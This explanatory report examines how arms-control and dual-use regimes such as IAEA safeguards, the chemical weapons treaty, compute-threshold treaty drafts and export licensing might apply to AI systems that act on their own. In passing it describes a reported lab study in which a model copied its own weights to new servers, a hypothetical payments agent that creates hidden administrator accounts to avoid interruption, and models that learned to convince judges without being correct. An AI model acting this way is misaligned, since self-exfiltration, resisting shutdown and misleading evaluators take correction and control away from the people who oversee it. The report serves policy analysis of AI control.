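# Weapons and dual-use controls and their fit for AI systems that act on their own

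## Weapons rules, dual-use rules and AI systems that act on their own

Weapons control is the set of treaties, national laws and technical procedures that states use to ban, limit or monitor the means of large-scale harm. Dual-use control covers a wider class of technology, which has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones, such as a chemical used to make both pesticide and nerve agent. Most of these rules date from the twentieth century, and their drafters had armies, companies and terrorists in mind. Governments and researchers now ask whether the same rules could govern advanced artificial intelligence. The hardest case is an AI system that pursues goals, or acquires power, that no person gave it.

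### What the instruments do

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts arms control by the stage in a weapon's life at which it applies. Nonproliferation treaties keep states from acquiring the underlying technology. Bans, such as those on landmines and cluster munitions, forbid states to make or stockpile the weapon but don't restrict the technology. Other treaties limit the number of weapons in peacetime or restrict their use in war. This scheme fits agreements between states about weapons, but the debate over AI also draws on laboratory rules and criminal law, so it helps to sort the instruments by what each one does.

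- Some prohibit a weapon. States that joined the 1972 treaty on germ weapons, whose wording the UN disarmament office gives in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, promise never to develop or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes.
- Some inspect a material. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can send inspectors at another state's request and have outside laboratories test the samples, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does comparable work on nuclear material.
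- Some license a transfer. An export licence lets a government decide who abroad may receive listed goods, software or knowledge, and in October 2022 the United States began to require one for the most advanced AI chips bound for China.
- Some review a weapon before use. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges a member state to check each new weapon against international law, so an army that wants a battlefield laser has to ask whether it breaches the ban on lasers that permanently blind.
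- Some contain a hazard. Staff who handle Ebola virus work in sealed suits behind airlocks and air filters, because the people who wrote the rules expected that sooner or later somebody would drop a vial.
- Some punish a user. Even a country of low Pacific atolls has a law for this: the Republic of Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006* (2006) has a part on offences that covers chemical weapons and the import and export of toxic chemicals.

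States often apply several kinds of control to one substance. A nerve agent, for example, is subject to a prohibition, an inspection regime, export licensing and criminal law.

### The actor, the object and the act

Most of the list is based on one account of how harm happens. A state or a person (the actor) intends harm, needs an item that is hard to get (the object), and uses it to do something forbidden (the act). Inspections and export licences target the object. If enriched uranium is scarce and someone is counting it, a government can learn a good deal without knowing anyone's intentions. Criminal law targets the actor, and weapons reviews consider the act in advance.

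The definition of a chemical weapon combines intent with type and quantity. The treaty text that the OPCW publishes counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities match those purposes. The same drum of chlorine can therefore be a weapon or a water-treatment supply, depending on what somebody intends to do with it and whether the amount fits that purpose. The quantity test matters a great deal in practice because inspectors can measure how much of a chemical is present.

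In the history that CNAS reviewed, fear of reprisal kept armies complying with limits on weapons in the heat of war. Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier they caught with one. That kind of restraint works only on an actor who can be frightened. The people who run an AI system can be, but it is unclear whether the system itself responds dependably to threats.

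Rules on laboratory containment and nuclear plant safety apply whether or not anyone intends harm, as do treaties that cap missile numbers. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, a state that launches a satellite must pay for harm on the ground even if nobody was at fault. International law also requires states to take reasonable steps to prevent activities under their jurisdiction from seriously harming others. A state can breach this duty, known as due diligence, through carelessness alone.

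These exceptions deserve more attention than they usually get in arms control, because an AI system that acts on its own fits the standard picture badly. It is both the object and the actor, and it has no legal standing. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a panel of forty scientists similarly writes that existing institutions do not fit AI agents that can do damage "without an identifiable human in the loop". The panel later writes that most of the instruments needed already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. This remark closes a discussion that also covers disinformation and children's rights, so it only modestly supports the idea that weapons rules in particular will be enough.

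### Training, weights, chips and copies

Controls on the object can work for AI only if there is an object to control. Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They build a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and feed it enormous amounts of data. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units whenever the output is wrong. These strengths, called model weights, are the learned numbers that make up the trained model.

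According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Lawmakers can measure the computation used in training and write rules that apply only above a certain amount, called a compute threshold. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, instead defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed figure.

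Chips resemble uranium in the ways that matter to an inspector, because they are physical, scarce and unevenly spread. The United Nations panel cites estimates that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Weights are unlike uranium because they are a file, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them. A developer can also copy part of a model's ability without the file, by training a smaller "student" model on the stronger model's answers. Bengio and colleagues give a reported cost of about $10,000 for one such exercise, not counting the student's original training.

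A model by itself only produces output. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that lets it plan, use tools and continue from one step to the next. An autonomous AI system, in the sense that matters for weapons rules, chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Unlike uranium, which cannot move itself, such a system may be able to handle its own weights. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers when it got the chance.

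### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. An accident is unintended harm that results from a fault or mistake while operators can still correct the system. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts in ways its operators do not want and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. Power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains resources, access or protection from shutdown that nobody granted it.

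Suppose a bank puts an AI agent in charge of its payments. A thief who talks the agent into emptying accounts is misusing it. If the agent misreads a currency field and overpays a thousand suppliers before a clerk halts it, that is an accident. It is power-seeking if the agent, told to keep payments flowing whatever happens, creates spare administrator accounts so that no one can interrupt it. If staff then try to shut it down and fail, they have lost control of it.

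Few dispute that misuse should be separated from other AI risks. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use from malfunctions, which include both loss of control and ordinary unreliability. The World Internet Conference report lists criminal misuse separately from catastrophic risks such as loss of control over highly autonomous systems. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein distinguishes people who might use AI to make weapons from models that deceive their makers or "go rogue".

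There is much less agreement on what counts as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety group Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and found no consensus. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The European Union's code for AI developers, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), treats loss of control as a systemic risk but does not necessarily imply that it is irreversible. Definitions from older industries did not help either, since carmakers, for example, can use the phrase to mean a skid.

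Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and their example is human extinction. The broader usage seems better for judging weapons rules, because an inspection that began only once recovery was impossible would be useless. However, Stix and colleagues also warn that people will stop listening if every small deviation is called loss of control.

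The categories also overlap. A person might order an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that such systems ought to be free of it. That would begin as misuse and end as loss of control, but there would still be a person to prosecute. Loss of control can also occur without any system resisting people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system seeks to undermine control, from accidental ones, such as many agents competing for energy or financial liquidity faster than people can step in. Accidental cases call for something like a circuit breaker, while adversarial cases call for an escalating response.

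An AI system can develop an unwanted aim that nobody wrote down. Misalignment is a system's tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what people intend, and Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were right, without making them right more often. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

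In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a different origin for power-seeking, which they define as acquiring power in ways the designers did not intend, as a step towards an objective that somebody assigned. In the bank example, a person set the aim and only the means were unauthorised, whereas nobody told the coin-collecting agent to prefer a location. That difference could matter in court. Huang and colleagues also borrow from criminology the idea that harmful conduct requires motive, capability and weak control together, while granting that AI systems are not human actors. This idea can be extended to describe a machine, but whether the law can hold anyone to account for a machine's "motive" is a separate problem.

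Autonomous weapons are different from AI systems that pursue aims nobody set, though public debate often conflates the two. An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without further approval once someone has given it a targeting task. For example, a crew launches an Israeli Harpy drone towards an area, where it circles until it detects a radar transmitter, then dives on it. People chose the area, the hour and the kind of target, so investigators can trace a strike on the wrong radar back to those choices. An AI system with an aim nobody set may carry no weapon and may never leave a data centre, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover the bank's agent. Research tends to follow the same divide. CNAS examined military uses of AI, while the World Internet Conference report leaves out military settings.

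### Five positions and three questions

There are five competing views on what to do with existing weapons and dual-use rules. Advocates of inspection want an international body to inspect AI development on site. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called "something like an IAEA for advanced AI systems" a compelling idea in a 2024 talk that Goldstein quotes. Advocates of supply control would use export licences to restrict who gets chips and model weights, because they think dangerous systems cannot be built without them. Advocates of deterrence expect states to hold back if rivals credibly threaten to sabotage any AI project that looks likely to run out of control or to dominate them. A group of lawyers argues that weapons law and the international law on when states are responsible for wrongful acts already apply and mainly need enforcing. Others think weapons are the wrong comparison and would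 contain advanced AI as laboratories contain pathogens.

They disagree about whether anyone can measure and verify limits on AI. Inspectors would need to do this, and so would a state that threatens sabotage, since it cannot deter a project it cannot detect. They also disagree about whether rules made for people cover acts that no person ordered, a problem that is most serious for the lawyers and least serious for those who favour containment. Finally, they disagree about whether states would accept limits and enforce them on one another, when the AI capabilities they gave up might be worth more to them than any weapon they have so far agreed to ban.

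## The case for inspection treaties on the nuclear and chemical model

Advocates of inspection can point to institutions that already do much of what they want done for AI. International inspectors count reactor fuel in most countries that have any, and they have watched armies destroy their nerve gas. A similar AI treaty would limit how developers build the most powerful systems and send outside inspectors to check compliance. Whether this approach would work for AI depends on how inspectors do their job, which is mostly bookkeeping.

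### How nuclear inspectors work

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes nuclear power and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept the agency's safeguards.

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics*, countries begin by declaring the type, quantity, location and use of their nuclear material. They also submit the design of every plant, and for a new plant they do this before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors visit to check whether the building matches the design.

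The agency then audits the declaration. Inspectors count fuel assemblies and containers of powder, measure some of them, and compare the results with the state's figures and the operator's records, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. A reactor is fairly easy to audit because its fuel comes in countable pieces. A plant that handles uranium as powder or dissolves spent fuel is harder to audit because some of the material sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error, so the books never balance exactly. The agency treats the gap statistically. Planners choose how much to measure so that inspectors would have a 90% chance of noticing a given missing amount in the more demanding checks and a 20% chance in the less demanding ones. They usually set the chance of a false alarm at 5% or below.

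Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal on a storage cask shows whether anyone has opened it since the last count, though it will not stop a thief. Inspectors treat a lost or damaged seal as a possible anomaly even when nothing else looks wrong, so an operator gains little by breaking one and claiming it was an accident.

The agency gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections in some cases and a week's in others. A heading in Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of slides on the agency, calls inspections "hardly" surprising. The agency can also ask for a special inspection, for which it gives notice "as promptly as possible".

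An inspector who checks only declared material will never find a plant that the state left off its list. After the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the IAEA began a reform in 1993 that led to the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol gives the agency more information and access to more places, so that inspectors can look for undeclared material and activities. If they find no sign of either, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it can draw that conclusion only about declared material. In June 2025 the IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with a protocol in force, out of 191 with safeguards agreements.

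The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish states itself, but its Board of Governors can refer them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Board has 35 member states, 13 of which hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security arrangements for lessons about AI and describes one referral to the Council, in which Iran's hidden nuclear programme led to UN sanctions and then to the 2015 deal that limited it.

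### Eight kilograms and one month

The agency's standard agreement defines the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". A group of technical experts spent several years turning "timely" and "significant" into numbers, which they submitted in 1977. The experts intended these numbers as guidelines for planning inspections, not as hard requirements.

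A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough for a state to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least a fifth of it is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. These amounts allow for material lost in cutting and casting, so they exceed what the bomb itself must contain.

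The time limits are based on the need to detect a theft before the bomb is finished. The experts therefore asked how long a state would need to turn stolen material into the metal parts of a weapon, which they called the conversion time. They assumed that the state had already prepared hidden workshops, rehearsed the process on dummy metal, and built and tested the rest of the bomb. The agency then set its detection goals to roughly match the conversion times.

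| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

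The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the quantities and conversion times in its 2022 edition and the detection goals in its 2001 edition. The agency allows more time for detection in a state where it has already ruled out hidden activity.

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, thought the figures were too lenient. He accepted the 7 to 10 days because American workshops had made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. On that timescale, he argued, a detection goal of one month is about three times too long, and even prompt detection would leave diplomats no time to act. He also argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller.

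His most awkward example is a plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1% of that fuel, or 800 kilograms, is plutonium. If the accounts are uncertain by 0.5% to 1%, the uncertainty is 4 to 8 kilograms a year, so nobody could tell a loss of up to one significant quantity from measurement error. Some commercial plants are ten times that size.

Cochran's objections do not refute the method, but they show that its value depends on warning time, which is set by the slowest step between a permitted activity and a finished weapon. With low-enriched uranium that step takes months, so inspectors have time to act, but with separated plutonium they have very little. Anyone who wants to copy the system for AI should identify the equivalent slow step.

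The nuclear record is still impressive. By its own account, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024 and concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the agency reached the same conclusion for 75 states in 2025, that evaluations of another 63 were still open, and that no conclusion was possible about some of Iran's material.

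However, NPT safeguards apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept safeguards voluntarily, at selected facilities. An AI treaty would have to inspect the countries that lead in AI. START, the series of treaties by which Washington and Moscow cut their long-range nuclear forces, is a better precedent. Under START I, as Wasil and colleagues describe it, each side made routine and short-notice inspections of the other, and both agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. At certain sites, inspectors from the rival state kept watch around the clock and searched every vehicle and container big enough to hide a banned item. A joint commission settled disputes by consensus. The two states inspected each other for years while they had thousands of warheads pointed at each other, before Russia stopped inspections under the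 successor treaty.

### Chemicals, and germs without inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member, including the great powers. The OPCW enforces the treaty in 193 member states, and the treaty's drafters modelled it on the IAEA. But the drafters faced a harder problem with chemicals than with uranium, because thousands of ordinary factories handle chemicals that could be used as weapons or made into them.

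The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, according to how much legitimate use each has. Schedule 1 includes sarin, VX and mustard gas, which have almost none. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine and protection against attack. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and inks. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a choking gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

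Industry's obligations increase with the danger of the chemical and the volume produced. A state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and inspectors may visit once the site passes 200 tonnes. Members can extend the schedules, as they did in 2019 for the Novichok nerve agents. The schedules only determine where inspectors look first, and the ban covers any poison made for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed.

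Routine inspections check a plant against its declaration, much as in the nuclear system. Any member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 states can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Advocates can read this as a sign that the threat was enough to deter cheating, but it may just as well show that governments hesitate to accuse each other without proof.

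The Chemical Weapons Convention required members that owned chemical weapons to declare them and destroy them while inspectors watched. The United States finished last, in July 2023, which brought the total destroyed to more than 72,000 tonnes. No other inspection treaty has eliminated all declared stocks of a whole class of weapon. The process took 26 years and covered only the weapons that members declared, and Syria went on to use chemical weapons after it had joined.

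The Biological Weapons Convention is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Its ban is as broad as that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectorate or formal verification procedure. Members share information voluntarily, consult each other about suspicions and meet at review conferences. Wasil and colleagues blame this gap for the convention's failure to detect a large secret Soviet programme, which defectors exposed. They conclude that inspection powers have been vital to the nuclear and chemical agencies and that an AI agreement would need similar powers.

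This comparison isn't quite fair to the biological convention. Inspectors might have missed the programme too, because a vial of bacteria can grow into a weapon in a small room. The United States rejected a verification protocol in 2001, partly because inspectors could have taken trade secrets from its drug and biotechnology companies. In December 2022 the members set up a working group with verification on its agenda, to finish no later than the next review conference, which is due by the end of 2027. As of 2026 the convention still has no inspectors. AI could pose similar problems for inspectors, because model weights are also small, easy to copy and commercially valuable.

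### Proposals for AI

An AI inspector needs something to count, and most proposals choose computation, measured in basic arithmetic operations called floating-point operations, or FLOP. A large training run takes so many that people write the total as a power of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a trillion trillion.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts with national laws requiring developers to report any planned training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Over time, a government could require a risk assessment before training starts, and later its own approval. Auditors would check how large data centres use their chips, and regulators could eventually block the release of models that failed testing. An International AI Agency would then do for these national systems what the IAEA does for national nuclear accounts. It would begin by testing models, help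 governments agree on common safeguards, monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. The agency would forbid secret or substandard training but would not ban any level of capability, and its oversight would run from the planning of a model to its release.

His second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, is modelled on the NPT, which offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. Under the agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the new agency had certified its regulation of AI. Each of these chips would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said. Belfield thinks this could work better than its nuclear model, because each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps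 in making AI chips have between one and three. He also says the plan would fail if algorithms improved, if training were spread over many small sites, or if more computation stopped yielding more capable models.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a Compute Pause Button, a system of controls that would apply before a dangerous model exists and stop all training above a fixed amount of computation. It gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of the ceilings often cited in regulatory proposals. Some limits would be built into the hardware, so that chips could not exceed a fixed total or would stop working without a current licence. Others would be legal, such as production quotas and export rules. The paper compares the arrangement to income tax, where the tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold it before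 paying wages, and auditors check the books later. Likewise, a treaty would define the ceiling, licences and locked chips would block most violations beforehand, and auditors would examine supply chains and computing logs for the rest.

The most complete text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with a commentary on every article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people learn to build it safely, which could take decades.

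The draft has tiers, rather like the chemical schedules. Training below 10²² FLOP is unrestricted. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs permission and accepts monitoring, and above 10²⁴ training is illegal. Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* describes the process for a developer in the middle tier. The company submits its code, its data and an estimate of the computation to a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve. The inspectorate then monitors the run, may examine the model at agreed points and can pause the work if it objects to what it finds.

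The controls also cover chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is set there because someone cheating with an unmonitored cluster of that size could reach the middle tier quite easily but would take much longer to reach the forbidden one. If one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen would need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where the middle tier begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the forbidden tier begins.

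The draft also bans some research, a provision that even Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea. They include it because algorithms improve, and on the estimate they use, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold every year. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twenty times the draft's legal limit. After less than three years of such improvement, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit. The draft would therefore forbid work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips, while allowing narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

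Almost every article in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a precedent in an earlier treaty. The central prohibition copies the form of the NPT's first article, short-notice inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the rules for gathering chips into known places follow START. Scher and colleagues write that precedent shows states can agree to such measures, but does not show that the measures would work for AI. They also call their numbers best guesses.

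Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), who come from the field of nuclear non-proliferation, have a broader aim in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*. They argue that AI laboratories have become powerful enough to change global security faster than governments can write rules, and that a decision to release a model can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. They present a new initiative that would bring governments, AI companies and security experts together to shape the technology early, before today's choices limit later ones. This process would come before decisions about what to ban or whom to send as inspectors. The proposal overlaps most clearly with the other schemes in its attention to model release, which the computation limits largely ignore.

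| Proposal | What it forbids | Who checks | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency (Belfield) | Secret or substandard training of the largest models | National regulators, overseen by the agency | Planning, training and release |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Advanced chip imports by states without certified rules | Auditors using a chip registry | Before training |
| Compute Pause Button (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Training above a computation ceiling | Auditors of supply chains and computing logs | Before training |
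| Draft superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Coalition Technical Body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Research, chip supply and training |

The thresholds differ a hundredfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, which reflects a disagreement about purpose. Belfield wants governments to closely scrutinize a few very large projects. Scher and colleagues want a safety margin so wide that nobody has to know exactly where the danger starts. Some models that were already public when they wrote exceed their limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times the computation they would allow.

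### Stopping the builders

These schemes target the people who would build an AI system, and advocates see this as their main advantage. If a treaty stops people from building the system, it does not have to deter or bargain with it. Before training begins, there is no system with aims of its own, only a plan, a budget and a building full of chips. Anyone who could break the rules at that point is a person, a company or a state, and can lose money, reputation or liberty. Weapons rules still fit at this stage because they do not yet have to control a machine that acts for itself.

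The nuclear system supports this idea more closely than its admirers usually mention. When IAEA analysts plan their work in a country, they list every technically plausible route to a bomb and decide how to watch each one. The agency's glossary specifies that they do this without judging whether the state intends to take any of them. An inspectorate built this way is well suited to AI, because nobody can tell in advance what a system will aim to do. Inspectors would not have to settle whether a planned model would obey its developers or turn against them, as long as they could tell how large the training run was.

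Scher and colleagues also argue that developers should stop well short of the point at which a model might acquire dangerous abilities, because they cannot reliably predict where that point is and may discover it only after training the model. They say capability tests cannot replace the limit, because a test finds only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. Al Ramiah and colleagues make the same point and would use tests to adjust the limit as algorithms improve.

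Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If he is right, AI is in one respect easier to control by treaty than nuclear weapons, which protect the states that own them. A government that cheated on a superintelligence ban would endanger its own population along with everyone else's. But the argument depends on governments believing in the danger. A leader who expects to control the system will see an advantage in building it, and will suspect that rivals do too.

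The precedents also suggest how to make membership attractive. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA helps its members with nuclear power and the OPCW helps them with peaceful chemistry. Belfield's chips would be a similar benefit, as would access to safe AI applications, which MIRI's draft is meant to preserve by letting existing models keep running.

Time is a more serious difficulty. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has said that a real slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's observation that earlier verification regimes took decades to build, to which the company adds: "We don't have that long." The history above supports the point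 about decades, since the IAEA was forty years old when it got the Additional Protocol.

Belfield concedes that the institutions he proposes might take years or decades to build, but he expects progress to come in small steps and thinks governments have already taken the first ones. MIRI also proposes a gradual path, starting with domestic tracking of chips, then advance notice of large training runs, and finally binding limits. It expects that a near miss or a surge of public alarm could speed up this process. That is possible, but a strategy that needs an alarming event can work only if the event is both frightening enough to prompt action and survivable.

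### Once the system exists

Scher and colleagues say their proposed halt must come before anyone has trained a dangerous system. If a model can do catastrophic harm simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures than those in the draft. They say the same of AI that can automate much of AI research, since it could find efficient algorithms that make chip limits useless. Leading developers already hand a growing share of their research to their own models, so this condition is harder to meet now than when MIRI published the draft.

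A state that steals low-enriched uranium still needs months to turn it into a weapon. The IAEA calls this delay conversion time, and it gives inspectors a chance to detect the theft. For AI, the slow steps are gathering the chips and training the model. After that there may be no delay, since a stolen copy of the weights can run at once. A detection goal of one month, or even one day, would be of little use for a model that was ready to run when it was stolen.

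The scheme also does not cover ordinary misbehaviour by a permitted system. One example is the bank's payments agent discussed above, which creates spare administrator accounts so that no one can interrupt it. Its developer could have trained it legally years earlier, and the bank could run it on approved chips in a monitored building. An inspector enforcing a limit on computation could correctly conclude that those chips were not training a forbidden model, but would not learn from that check what the running agent was trying to do.

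The remedies in MIRI's draft also assume a human opponent. Members may respond to a violation with sanctions, asset freezes or visa bans, and in an emergency with a narrow cyber or military attack on the facility. Asset freezes would not work against an AI system that has no assets in its own name. An attack on a data centre might stop a model that runs only there, but it would not reach copies on other machines.

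Belfield's broader scheme does somewhat better here, because regulators could test a model before release and refuse permission. Such a test still depends on the system behaving as it would outside the test, and it comes too late if the model causes trouble inside the company first. The chip registries in both plans would be of some help after a loss of control. A government searching for a runaway system would have a list of the places with enough computing power to run many copies of it, and contact details for the people who could switch them off. The registries would not help find a small model running on a few unregistered chips.

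## The case for controlling supply through export licences

Export licensing is already law in the main supplier countries and officials can use it fast, whereas a new inspectorate for AI would need a treaty, a trained staff and probably many years. On 12 June 2026 the US government sent a letter to one company, and by midnight two of the world's most capable AI models had gone offline everywhere. Advocates of supply control want to use this kind of power to decide who gets advanced chips and model weights. They assume that nobody can build or run a dangerous system without parts that somebody else must supply.

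### How export licensing works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter first finds the item's code on the control list, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. The exporter then checks the code against the destination, the customer and the intended use. Unless the sale needs no licence or falls under a standing exception, the exporter must apply for one. Officials review applications either case by case or with a presumption of denial.

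American export controls still apply to an item after it leaves the country. A trader in Singapore who resells a controlled chip to Iran needs an American licence. The foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to certain chips made abroad with American tools or designs, so officials in Washington can block a sale of chips made in Taiwan.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Showing a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer on a work visa in California can therefore require a licence.

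Catch-all powers cover items that are not on any list. For example, an exporter needs a licence for an ordinary pump if it knows the pump is going to a nuclear weapons programme. The bureau can also require a single company to get a licence to export a named item by sending it an is-informed letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect at once and skips the public comment that a new regulation normally requires. The bureau had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

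Export controls by one country achieve little if other countries sell the same thing. Forty-two states coordinate their controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996 to replace a Cold War committee that had kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. Members agree on common lists by consensus and tell each other about certain sales and refusals. The arrangement is voluntary, so each government decides on its own licences and no member can veto another's sale. China is not a member. Since Russia, which is a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022, the consensus rule has made it hard to add new entries to the lists, so the United States and some allies have begun to adopt matching controls outside the arrangement.

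Wassenaar members have tried to control hacking tools before. In 2013 they added software that creates or operates "intrusion software" to their control list. Security researchers protested that the wording would force them to get a licence before warning a foreign colleague about a flaw, and members narrowed it in 2017. A very similar dispute arose in June 2026.

### From chips to model weights

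The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) makes the fullest official case for supply control in AI. Developers need large clusters of advanced chips to train leading models, so a government that controls the chips can influence who trains them. The weights that result from training deserve protection as well, because rivals usually lack them, while a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct.

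Chips suit this strategy unusually well. Very few companies can make them, as Belfield points out in his treaty proposal, and most of those companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it. Chips also have serial numbers and need buildings with very large electricity supplies.

The bureau bases its argument on the risk of misuse. It describes foreign armed forces that want better targeting and surveillance, amateurs who want help with a chemical or biological weapon, and states that want to attack computer networks. It also quotes a statement in a 2024 White House memorandum that harm "could occur even without malicious intent" when AI systems lack adequate protection. The bureau comes no closer than this to discussing loss of control in its account of the risks, and its proposed controls govern who receives an item, not how the item behaves.

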